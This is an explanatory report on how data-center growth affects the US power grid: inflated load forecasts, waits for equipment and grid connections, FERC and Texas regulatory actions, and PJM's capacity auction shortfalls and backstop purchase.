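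Wilson and colleagues think the data-center part of the forecast is about 25 GW too high. Their main benchmark is a 2024 estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen, which used expected chip shipments to project 65 GW of new demand by 2030. A database of announced projects lists about 60 GW scheduled to open before 2029.

They also found a warning sign in the forecasts themselves. Load factor is average use divided by peak use, and the forecast growth implies a load factor of 96%:

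166 GW × 8,760 hours × 96% ≈ 1,400 TWh a year

Large data centers served by Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, had a load factor (average demand as a share of peak demand) of 82% in 2024. Electric heating in New York explains some of the gap between this figure and the forecasts, because it adds energy use in winter without raising the summer peak. But some forecasters seem to have assumed that large customers run at full load all year.

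Brooks and colleagues, also at Grid Strategies, used these findings to criticize NERC's assessment in March 2026. In addition to double counting, they argue, shortages of chips, transformers and circuit breakers will hold back projects, and no single utility can tell which of its customers will go without this equipment. Regulated utilities can earn a return on what they build, so some have a reason to forecast high demand. They also object that NERC counts data centers once they have made commitments that trigger planning studies, but counts power plants only after they have finished their studies and signed a connection agreement.

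Some of the doubtful demand is unrelated to AI. Plants that make hydrogen with electricity account for 8–9 GW of the growth in large loads that ERCOT forecast through 2030. All such plants in the U.S. had a combined capacity of 116 MW in 2024, and Congress has since shortened the period in which new ones can qualify for a tax credit.

The four environmental groups that commissioned the review have an interest in its conclusion. Trump administration officials have used NERC's warnings to argue for keeping old power plants open. In a reply quoted by Utility Dive, NERC defended its procedure, saying it had "evaluated all assessment areas using published criteria" and had considered several kinds of evidence, but it did not address the duplicates.

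NERC did not simply add up every project in the queue, though its forecast may still include duplicates. In January, John Moura, its director of reliability assessment, told reporters, "We're taking quite a bit of a haircut", according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. The Texas forecasts support this. NERC's assessment puts the state's summer peak at 154 GW in 2035, with 23 GW of data centers, while ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2032 is more than twice that peak.

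The critics' chip argument is also out of date, because TD Cowen made its estimate in May 2024, before the four hyperscalers raised their spending to as much as $725 billion a year. If a fifth of that is spent abroad, the rest would buy roughly 7–11 GW of AI data centers in the United States each year. Five years at that rate would add 35–55 GW, and other builders would add more, so a total of 65 GW looks easy to reach. Reaching 90 GW would require spending to keep growing, as the companies say it will, and the new sites to draw most of their capacity at peak demand.

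Recent forecast cuts support the critics' argument about delays. In May 2026, NERC lowered its expected summer demand for Texas by 4.5%, partly because large loads were using less power at peak times than planners had assumed. A NERC analyst quoted by Utility Dive attributed recent cuts in several areas to "slower than expected interconnection rates". In January, PJM had already lowered its forecast peaks through 2032, although it still predicts strong growth over 20 years. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM cut its summer 2026 forecast by 0.7% for large loads after stricter vetting, 0.5% for a weaker economy and 0.1% for electric vehicles.

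The largest number in circulation is a total of requests, not a forecast. *The Paradox of AI Infrastructure*, by the market research firm TBR, reports that US data-center developers have requested 1,066 GW, equal to about 83% of the country's large-scale generating capacity. Texas alone could account for some 40% of that. TBR cites an August 2026 Bloomberg study, "Most Power Sought for US Data Centers Will Never Materialize", which found that utilities and grid operators can commit to serve about 28% of the requested power. The 1,066 GW figure probably comes from the same study. Even 28% would be about 300 GW, more than three times the data-center growth in the utilities' own forecasts to 2030.

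### When forecasts are too low

Utilities have also recently forecast too little growth. In 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 24 GW in five years. In NERC's figures, which cover a somewhat larger area, peak demand rose nearly that much in three years, from about 842 GW in 2023 to 865 GW in 2026. Even so, the newest forecast looks high, because growth of 166 GW in five years would be about 33 GW a year, more than four times the recent pace.

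Texas demand on July 22 passed the previous day's record soon after noon and stayed well above the forecast into the evening, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust*. Demand has also been high outside peak hours. In the week ending August 22, average Texas demand was 10% higher than in any week of summer 2025, according to Mey (2026) of the US Energy Information Administration.

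Low demand doesn't prove that the customers were imaginary, because some may still be waiting for a connection. Wilden (2026), in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, reports that Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connections in Texas to have no matching generation by 2030. If so, the Texas peak will stay well below what customers wanted, and a forecaster who heavily discounted their requests will seem to have judged them correctly, even though a shortage of generation held demand down.

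A forecast that is too low also takes longer to correct, because the utility must begin years of planning and construction after the demand has arrived. A utility that overestimated demand can postpone a plant it has not started, although customers may have to pay for one it has finished. ERCOT has warned that developers can now build large loads faster than it can study and approve the transmission lines to serve them. According to the Yicai report, an AI data center takes less than 18 months to build, while the wait for a large transformer is more than two years. Siemens Energy's order book for gas turbines is full until 2030. Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, reports that analysts regard the easier summer of 2026 as a reprieve and expect pressure from data centers to return by 2030.

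Utilities can limit the damage from either error by spending in stages. Studies, permits and land cost far less than a finished plant, so a utility can prepare for high demand and commit most of the money only when customers have signed contracts and paid deposits. But even if the doubtful projects drop out and the disputed 25 GW is removed, the national forecast is still 141 GW of growth in five years, nearly four times the recent pace.

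## Why does it take years to connect a data center?

A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The large transformer that connects it to the transmission network takes about two and a half years to arrive, and a new power line usually takes longer. Studies, permits and testing add more time unless the utility can do several of these jobs at once.

### From request to power

A developer that wants 300 MW for a new campus applies to the local utility and pays a deposit or a study fee. A 2025 Texas law set a minimum fee of $100,000 and required developers to show that they control the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). The fee is tiny next to the cost of a 300 MW campus, but speculative applications slowed after the requirements took effect.

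Engineers then add the campus to a computer model of the grid. In a load-flow study, they calculate how much power would run through every line and transformer at times of high demand, and what the voltage would be at every substation. Both have to stay within limits even with any one major piece of equipment out of service, and many requests fail this test. For example, suppose an area uses 400 MW and gets it over two lines, each able to carry 500 MW. If either line fails, the other can carry everything. With the new campus, the area uses 700 MW. The two lines together still have 300 MW to spare, but if one fails, the other would be 200 MW over its limit. The utility therefore has to add a line or strengthen the existing ones.

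A stability study covers the first seconds after a fault, such as a lightning strike on a line. Engineers simulate whether the voltage recovers and whether nearby generators stay synchronized. They need a model of how the data center's equipment will react, and ERCOT removed 20 GW of Texas projects because their developers had not sent one.

Where grid operators have a formal process for large loads, the studies often take about nine months, and the volume of new requests is causing further delays, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026), a summary of recent federal orders by the law firm White & Case. Requests also affect one another. If a project ahead of the 300 MW campus in the queue drops out, the campus may no longer need the upgrade designed for it, and engineers may have to rerun the model.

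Once the design is settled, the utility estimates the cost and signs a contract with the developer. It then seeks permits and land rights, orders equipment and builds. Before energizing the new substation, technicians test the transformer, the circuit breakers and the controls. The campus then raises its demand in stages.

The table compares the longest of these steps with the time it takes to build the data center. The equipment times are averages from a mid-2025 survey in Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. The line time is an International Energy Agency estimate for advanced economies, and the building time comes from the data company Sightline Climate (2026).

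| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Grid studies | about 9 months |
| Switchgear delivery | 44 weeks (10 months) |
| Large transformer delivery | 128 weeks (29 months) |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years |
| Data-center construction | 12–18 months |

Even a campus that needs no new line would wait 38 months if the utility ordered the transformer only after finishing the studies. If the developer started construction on the day it applied and finished in 18 months, the completed data center would wait another 20 months for power. Ordering the transformer on the first day would cut that gap to 11 months, but the buyer would risk paying for a unit that doesn't fit the final design.

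Some developers order equipment early anyway. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, won the contract partly by promising to power up part of the site within a year of starting construction. Bloomberg (2026) reported that it relied on early equipment orders to do this. Amazon and Microsoft also said they plan electrical equipment purchases in advance. Eighteen months is unrealistic for a developer starting without land. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to finishing a data center.

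### Why large transformers are scarce

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and that field produces a voltage in the other coil. The number of turns in each coil sets the ratio:

output voltage ÷ input voltage = output turns ÷ input turns

If a transformer's output coil has a tenth as many turns as its input coil, 345,000 volts becomes 34,500 volts, with ten times the current. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers typically build them to order, so factories can't stock them and utilities can't easily swap them. Their cores need grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetizes easily in one direction and so wastes less energy as heat. According to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026), only one US mill makes this steel.

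American transformer manufacturers had little reason to expand before the boom. US electricity use fell 1% between 2010 and 2020, then rose 7% by 2025, Wood Mackenzie reports. Demand for substation power transformers has increased 116% since 2019, according to POWER Magazine. Demand for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage, has grown 274%, mostly because every new wind or solar farm needs one. Utilities are also replacing old units. Prices for power transformers are up 77%, and imports supplied an estimated 80% of the US market in 2025.

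Published waiting times for transformers range from just over a year to five years, mainly because some are averages and others are worst cases. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest. Wood Mackenzie's averages are higher, at 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for step-up units. The chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, gave waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reported in November that an order can take more than three years. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* (2026) gives three to five years for the biggest units.

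The Next Web also presents an average wait of nearly 128 weeks as current. That figure matches Wood Mackenzie's from the second quarter of 2025, so it probably comes from the same survey and doesn't show whether waits have changed since.

Estimates differ on how much transformer waits have grown. Tuddenham reports that lead times for transformers in general quadrupled in four years, from about six months to more than two years. The Next Web puts the normal wait for large units before the boom at 24–30 months, which would mean that the average has barely changed and only the longest waits have grown. Wood Mackenzie estimates that waits have doubled or tripled since 2019, to as long as four years, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

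A Johns Hopkins University study described by Tuddenham forecasts that if electricity demand stays high over the next four years, the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers and 30% short of other critical grid equipment. Data centers could account for up to two thirds of the shortfall. A trade disruption that cut materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70% would widen the transformer gap to about 25%. With modest demand growth, there would be enough transformers, but other equipment would still be 16% short. The projected shortage therefore depends partly on the same uncertain demand forecasts that utilities use to plan the grid.

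New factories should help. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity in 2026, led by the United States. One gigavolt-ampere of transformers can carry roughly 1 GW, but power usually passes through several transformers on its way to a customer. Meanwhile, utilities and data-center companies are bidding for the same units. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects manufacturers to serve "whoever can pay the highest premium", which puts small utilities at a disadvantage.

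### Switchgear and power lines

Switchgear routes power and cuts off a faulty section of the network before it damages the rest. When a fallen tree short-circuits a line, sensors detect the surge in current and a circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second. A data center needs switchgear both at its substation and inside the building.

Switchgear takes an average of 44 weeks to arrive, according to Wood Mackenzie, so an order placed at the start of construction would arrive before an 18-month building was finished. But The Next Web reports that some suppliers have since sold nearly all their output through 2028. As with transformers, American factories can't keep up with demand, and builders depend on imports. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, yet one missing part can hold up the whole site. The data-center company Equinix has responded by investing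 in a switchgear factory.

The wires and towers of a transmission line are relatively simple products, and most of the delay comes before construction. A data center occupies one site, often bought from one willing seller, while a 100-mile line may cross hundreds of properties. The line's builder needs rights over each property, environmental reviews and approval from every state on the route. An objection at any stage can force a new route or lead to a court case.

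Utilities can sometimes avoid building a new line by carrying more power on existing ones. Operators can use sensors to detect when cool or windy weather allows a line to carry more current safely, and other devices to shift power from a crowded line to one with room. Tuddenham reports that the Department of Energy agreed in September to spend $1.9 billion on 31 projects of this kind. That is a small fraction of the roughly $1 trillion of investment that JPMorganChase estimates the grid needs through 2035.

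### Chips and buildings without power

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the best-known evidence that power is delaying AI computing. In a podcast interview in the fall of 2025, he said the company could end up with "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" and that this was already his problem. He also said he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. A shortage of these buildings can result from late construction as well as late grid connections, so the grid may not be the only cause.

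Responsibility for the delay is clearer in Santa Clara, California. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that two new data centers there, each designed for about 48 MW, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them. One belonged to Digital Realty, which had applied to build it in 2019, and the other to Stack Infrastructure. The utility was spending $450 million on upgrades that it expected to finish in 2028. The two buildings account for less than 0.2% of US data-center capacity, so they show that a finished data center can go without power for years, but not how often this happens.

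Microsoft's $5 billion spending cut in October 2026 is weaker evidence. The reported reason was that capacity from other companies was late, but that delay was not attributed to power and could have had other causes.

Nebius, which rents computing capacity to Microsoft, ran into several of these problems in New Jersey, although no evidence links that site to the October cut. Knuhtsen and colleagues tracked the site's construction through company statements and satellite images. The builder, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, but it took an estimated 10 to 11, which is still very fast for the industry. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took far longer than putting up the building.

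### Did developers delay or cancel half of the 2026 projects?

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that developers had delayed or canceled half of the US data centers planned for the year, a claim that began in February as a global forecast. Sightline Climate was then tracking 777 projects larger than 50 MW, announced since 2024 and totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Around 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress.

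In *Data center outlook*, Sightline's summary of the findings, Wang (2026) wrote that "it wouldn't be surprising" if 30–50% of the 2026 capacity were delayed. The range was a judgment based on 2025, when 26% of expected capacity was delayed and another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates. Sightline had found only nine canceled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and a record of nearly 6 GW had opened in 2025.

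On April 1, Bloomberg applied the claim to the United States and added cancellations, reporting that almost half of the data centers planned there for 2026 were likely to be late or canceled. It cited a Sightline estimate that only a third of the 12 GW due that year was under construction. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026) then stated the forecast as fact in its headline, although the article still called the delays a projection.

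The stated causes of the delays also differ. Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). A quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not disclosed how they would get power, and delays were most common among smaller and newer developers. Bloomberg emphasized shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries, and reliance on imports. Neither Wang nor Latitude Media breaks down the expected delays by cause, so the 30–50% figure doesn't measure delays due to the grid.

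Knuhtsen and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis think the claim is wrong because it counts projects that never had a realistic 2026 date. For example, Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, and promised only 50 MW of it for 2026, but some public estimates count all 1.2 GW as due that year. SemiAnalysis sees more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Over six months, its forecast of the data centers that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for leased data centers changed by less than 5%.

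SemiAnalysis sells a dataset that competes with Sightline's, but its main objection is sound. A developer with no financing, grid study or equipment orders had little chance of opening a data center in 2026, so its failure to open one is weak evidence about projects that had those things. SemiAnalysis is less convincing when it says that serious projects remain on schedule. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that by September, shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, were threatening even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies. SemiAnalysis itself expects an Oracle campus in New Mexico to get its first power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. Problems with permits and a pipeline, rather than the grid, delayed the campus,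 which was to generate its own electricity from gas.

### FERC's orders to six grid operators

On June 18, 2026, FERC told six grid operators to justify their rules for connecting large loads or propose better ones. Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs* (2026) lists them as PJM, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), MISO in the middle of the country, and the operators for California, New York and New England. ERCOT is excluded because its grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. The orders apply to any single site with a peak demand of 50 MW or more that connects at above 69 kilovolts.

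In October 2025, the Department of Energy had proposed broader federal rules for connecting loads of 20 MW or more directly to the interstate network, and state regulators objected. FERC instead relied on its existing power over transmission service and left retail rates and the location of data centers to the states.

According to White & Case, FERC wants to limit studies to 60–90 days and require stricter proof of readiness as a project advances. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests, which would help identify developers that have applied in several places for one campus. Large customers would also have to guarantee a minimum payment toward the transmission owner's costs, so that other customers don't pay for upgrades to serve a data center that never opens.

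The other three areas concern how a site gets its power. Grid operators must write clear rules for data centers beside power plants and set up faster studies for plants that would serve a large load no more than two substations away. They must also offer new transmission services to customers that can limit their demand when the grid is strained, including temporary service while upgrades are being built.

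Temporary service could save more time than faster studies. A customer that can run on limited power could start as soon as its own substation is ready, without waiting for new lines elsewhere in the network. Cutting the studies from nine months to three would take six months off the 38-month example above, but the transformer would still take 29 months. SPP already offers 90-day studies to large loads that come with their own generation, and FERC praised its approach.

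Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out that the orders change no rules. The grid operators had 30 days to report on their plans for adequate generation and 60 days, until August 17, to answer the rest. They could ask for a delay of up to 90 days, which could push some answers into November. Other parties then have 30 days to comment, and any new rules still need FERC's approval.

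### The Texas pause

Texas moved in the opposite direction on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit all data centers going through ERCOT's connection process. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) says the agencies must finish the audit "before any data center project moves forward", and that any project failing their requirements will be denied a connection. Abbott's letter to the two agencies, however, stops only additional approvals. One reason it gives is that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use.

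ERCOT had already planned to check several projects, but the order changed the timetable and added requirements, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The audit includes 250–300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand. Besides readiness to build, it covers resource use, ownership, public support and local effects, and it delays Batch Zero, the joint study of large projects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects* (2026). In August, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT released its questions about community impact on September 18.

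The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is more than half of Texas's record peak demand, so a large part of it must be capacity that would not have opened for years. A four-month pause may make little difference to a project that has ordered its transformer and is still waiting for it. It matters more when the equipment is ready and only the approval is missing.

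Texas environmental regulators resumed reviewing data-center permits in November (KXXV, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026; Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026). Those permits are separate from approval to connect to the grid, which still depends on the audit. On December 7, The Dallas Focal expected ERCOT to publish the audit's results that week (*ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact*, 2026).

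## Is there enough generating capacity?

Most of North America had more spare generating capacity in 2026 than a year earlier. The clearest shortage is in PJM, the region that includes northern Virginia's data centers. Its last two capacity auctions left it about 4% short of the supply it wants for the two years starting in June 2027. PJM calculated that gap from a demand forecast that utilities have since cut.

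### How the capacity auction works

Power plants in PJM sell capacity, a promise to be available later, as well as electricity. Customers can also sell capacity by promising to cut their use when PJM calls on them (demand response). PJM buys capacity for "delivery years" that run from June to May.

The amount it needs depends on the forecast of peak demand. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) sets a requirement of 156,013 MW, which implies a forecast peak of about 166 GW. PJM wants installed capacity 20% above the peak, because its models show that the region would then run short on only one day in ten years. It counts the average megawatt of installed capacity as 0.783 MW of accredited capacity:

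166 GW × 1.20 × 0.783 ≈ 156 GW

This is the reliability requirement. It is lower than the peak only because accredited capacity is a discounted measure.

Suppliers then offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. It compares the offers with a demand curve, set in advance, under which it will pay more when capacity is scarce. Every accepted supplier gets the same clearing price. At $325 per MW-day, a plant with 500 MW of accredited capacity earns about $59 million a year on top of its electricity sales. Some utilities stay out of the auction and meet the requirement with their own plants, which supplied 10.9 GW for 2028/29.

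PJM agreed with the governors of its 13 states and FERC to limit the price in four auctions. For 2028/29, the cap was $325 and the floor $175, and PJM rejected any offer above the cap. FERC approved the limits for 2028/29 and 2029/30 on April 28, 2026, according to *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) in Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter.

PJM normally holds its capacity auction three years ahead, which gives developers some time to build. It held the 2028/29 auction only about 23 months ahead, and the previous auction's schedule was also compressed. PJM is still catching up after FERC told it to pause its auctions during a dispute that began in 2016. In a statement in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-1556-000* (2026), a commissioner says PJM has been in "a constant state of triage" ever since.

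### Two shortfalls in a row

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Target reserve margin | Margin secured | Shortfall | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | none | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | none | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% | none | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 6,517 MW | $16.4 billion |
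| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 6,831 MW | $16.4 billion |

The price rose more than elevenfold in three auctions and then stayed at the cap. Customers pay less than the last column shows, because some utilities own plants or hold contracts that shield them from the auction price.

Early reports, including Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*, put the 2027/28 shortfall at 6.6 GW. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) later put it at 6,517 MW. A footnote in that report explains that some customers had committed to cut their use automatically when prices rise, by 106.5 MW in total. PJM subtracted that amount from the requirement, so the gap shrank without any new supply.

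Very little changed between PJM's last two auctions. The capacity requirement rose by 3.6 GW, but only about 1.3 GW of that came from higher forecast demand, mostly from large loads. The rest came from an accounting change, in which PJM raised the average accreditation of its power plants and so increased both the requirement and the measured supply. The 2028/29 auction secured only 525 MW of new capacity (317 MW from new plants and 208 MW from upgrades), down from 774 MW the year before. Demand response also fell slightly, to about 7 GW.

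PJM then simulated the 2028/29 auction without the cap or the floor. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and the total bill rose by $13.3 billion to $29.7 billion. PJM would have secured only 77 MW more, which was all the year-round capacity left on offer, and would still have been about 6,750 MW short. The simulation reuses the offers suppliers made in the real auction, and some might have offered more capacity if they had expected a higher price.

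### What a shortfall means

A shortfall two years ahead means "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk" (PJM, 2026). It doesn't mean that PJM expects blackouts. A 14.7% margin would give the region about 24 GW of installed capacity above the forecast peak, compared with 33 GW at the full 20%. The chance of running short would be higher than one day in ten years, though PJM hasn't said by how much.

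Older reserve margins are a poor guide to how serious this is. The 14.7% margin PJM has secured for 2028/29 equals its target for 2021/22, but PJM has since changed its methods to account for many plants failing at the same time, for example in severe cold, and its target has risen.

On July 2, 2026, PJM had very little spare capacity. Demand reached 162,713 MW shortly before 6 p.m., according to the PJM presentation *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026). Without demand response, it would have reached an estimated 168,158 MW, above the August 2006 record of 165,563 MW. Data centers were only part of the reason. Air conditioning drives summer peaks, and this was PJM's worst day on record for combined heat and humidity. But data centers use more than 7% of the region's electricity, and they also run on hot evenings.

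Some generators failed as demand approached its peak. Micek (2026) of S&P Global reports that forced outages reached at least 18.1 GW, compared with an average of 12.8 GW on the hottest days of recent summers. Demand response provided an estimated 6.1 GW. Plants running beyond their environmental permit limits, which the Department of Energy had temporarily relaxed, provided another 3.25 GW. A PJM manager said PJM had used every available generator that day.

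Supply was tightest in Baltimore, Washington and Dominion's territory in Virginia, where PJM was short of transmission as well as generation. At 5:36 p.m. it told all demand-response customers there to cut their use immediately. That evening it also warned data centers and other large customers that they might have to switch to their backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM never ordered the switch, although the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) notes that conditions "nearly compelled" it to.

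PJM's customers had no blackouts. *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), an account by the body that oversees reliability in much of the region, credits the emergency procedures. PJM also cut exports to its neighbors and was a net importer for part of July 3 and 4. E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* reports localized outages outside PJM, in Michigan, New York and Wisconsin, but power otherwise flowed throughout the heat wave. A second hot spell in mid-July was easier to manage. Demand in PJM peaked at 159 GW, and the region could send a steady 6 GW to MISO.

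These events took place in the 2026/27 delivery year, for which PJM had secured all the capacity it wanted. Its margin will be smaller in the following two years unless it finds more supply or demand is lower than forecast.

### Why PJM fell short

In its report on the first shortfall, PJM treats surging demand, mainly from data centers, as the main cause. Its forecast growth rate for demand jumped to three times the historical rate in January 2024, and later forecasts have continued the trend. PJM also cites projects that stall after it has approved them, local permits, slow equipment deliveries, and the price limits.

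Retirements had already removed most of the region's spare capacity. Plants with about 54 GW of capacity closed between 2011 and 2023, many of them old coal units. New gas plants replaced them while demand was flat, so reserves stayed above target. PJM blames the timing, because demand began rising quickly just after the surplus had gone. Coal capacity is still declining and was 2.9 GW lower in the 2028/29 results, although some of those units have converted to gas and still count as supply.

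PJM says it has fixed its process for connecting new plants, which critics have long blamed for being slow, and that the delays now come later. About 57 GW of projects have finished their studies and received or signed a connection agreement, but many have not been built. Since 2020, developers with signed agreements have abandoned about 24 GW of projects, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. Permits are the reason for 29% of missed construction milestones.

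PJM is judging its own work in the report, and one of the report's figures supports the critics. A plant that could open by June 2027 had probably joined the queue between 2015 and 2021, so its developer decided to invest before the data-center boom. A faster process would have let later projects respond to the boom. The reforms may well be working now, but they came too late for either auction.

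High prices couldn't have produced many new plants in time. The wait for gas turbines and the transformers that connect them has grown from 18 months to three or four years, and the full schedule for a typical gas plant has grown from 24 months to 44. An auction held less than two years before the capacity is needed can only attract new plants that were already under way.

The price cap accounts for little of the immediate shortage. In the 2027/28 auction, PJM rejected 810 MW of offers, about an eighth of the shortfall, because they were above the cap. In the next auction, removing the cap would have added only 77 MW. The stronger argument against the cap is that it could reduce supply in the longer term. A typical new gas plant costs $2.5 billion, and a developer who expects politicians to hold prices down may not build one. Owners of existing plants may also sell to neighboring regions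 that pay more.

Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy blames the system as a whole. She said it neither brings new capacity online nor encourages demand response, and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). In such a loop, a shortage leads to new rules, and the changing rules put off the investors who might have ended the shortage. PJM partly agrees, since it lists its own frequent rule changes among the deterrents to investment.

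Data-center growth is the main reason the capacity requirement is rising, while supply hasn't kept up because of plant retirements, slow grid connections and long waits for equipment. These supply problems would have mattered much less if demand had stayed flat. The evidence doesn't show exactly what share of the shortfall is due to data centers.

### The backstop procurement

PJM's rules call for a special auction after three consecutive large shortfalls. In January 2026, after the first, its board decided not to wait for two more. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out a plan with two parallel parts.

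In one PJM process, a consultancy matches data-center companies and other large customers with developers of new capacity, and the two sides sign private contracts. PJM asked for participants in June and expected the first matches in August. In the other process, PJM itself buys new capacity on behalf of customers to fill any remaining gap. A developer that finds no private partner can bid for a PJM contract, but the bid is binding, so the developer can't then leave for a private deal.

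The central purchase offers contracts of up to 15 years, while the regular auction covers one year at a time. Each winning project receives the price it offered, through a contract for differences. Suppose a battery developer offers capacity at $500 per MW-day and the regular auction clears at $325. The project earns $325 from the auction and a top-up of $175. If the auction price later rises to $550, the developer pays back $50. The average price of all the winning offers can't exceed $555, close to the price in PJM's simulation without a cap.

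Even if the purchase succeeds, it may not add enough capacity in time for 2028/29. PJM will choose the projects with the earliest start dates first, but projects opening as late as June 2032 can qualify. A winning project that opens late pays a penalty of 20% of its contract price and loses the contract after three years of delay.

The amount PJM plans to buy has changed repeatedly. Its target was 14,900 MW in April and 6,831 MW, the size of the latest shortfall, by July. In November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it could be as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

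If Jefferies is right, more than 90% of the 2028/29 shortfall would disappear without any new power plants. By the conversion above, forecast peak demand would have to fall by about 6.6 GW. Some of the data centers behind that demand may have been duplicates. Others may only be delayed, and one that opens in 2030 because its transformer arrived late will still need power then.

The new rules may also give utilities a reason to report less demand. Under the latest proposal, each area's share of the cost depends on how much its large loads are forecast to grow from the actual 2026 peak to 2028/29, so a utility that reports less growth will pay less. If a utility lowers its forecast, the forecast alone won't show whether it is correcting an inflated estimate or avoiding a bill.

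The schedule has also slipped. PJM originally planned to take bids from September 30 and publish the results by December 2, 2026. On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*, 2026). FERC wanted to look further at who pays, how much collateral the companies that supply customers must post, and what happens if a utility leaves PJM during the 15 years. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026), and PJM postponed the purchase.

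PJM filed a revised plan on October 29. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027. PJM would then recalculate the shortfall, subtract any new capacity secured through private contracts, and announce the results on May 10. PJM had wanted to finish the special purchase before its next regular auction, for 2029/30, which was due in December 2026.

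### The better news from elsewhere

NERC counted 58 GW more resources available for the 2026 summer peak than a year earlier, while demand had grown by 11 GW. The new resources included 16 GW of solar, 15 GW of batteries and 7 GW of gas. Utility Dive reports that the other 19 GW came from other types of plant and from changes in availability, such as nuclear reactors returning from maintenance, so not all of the 58 GW is new construction.

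As a result, only three regions and one smaller area faced possible shortages in abnormal summer conditions in 2026, down from six regions in 2025, according to a Reuters report republished by Human Progress as *NERC Says Strong Resource Additions Boost US Summer Grid Readiness* (2026). The areas at risk in 2026 were New England, the Pacific Northwest, Saskatchewan in Canada, and West Texas. MISO and ERCOT as a whole came off the list after their expected resources rose by 7% and 12% respectively. FERC's *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) found enough resources in every area under normal conditions.

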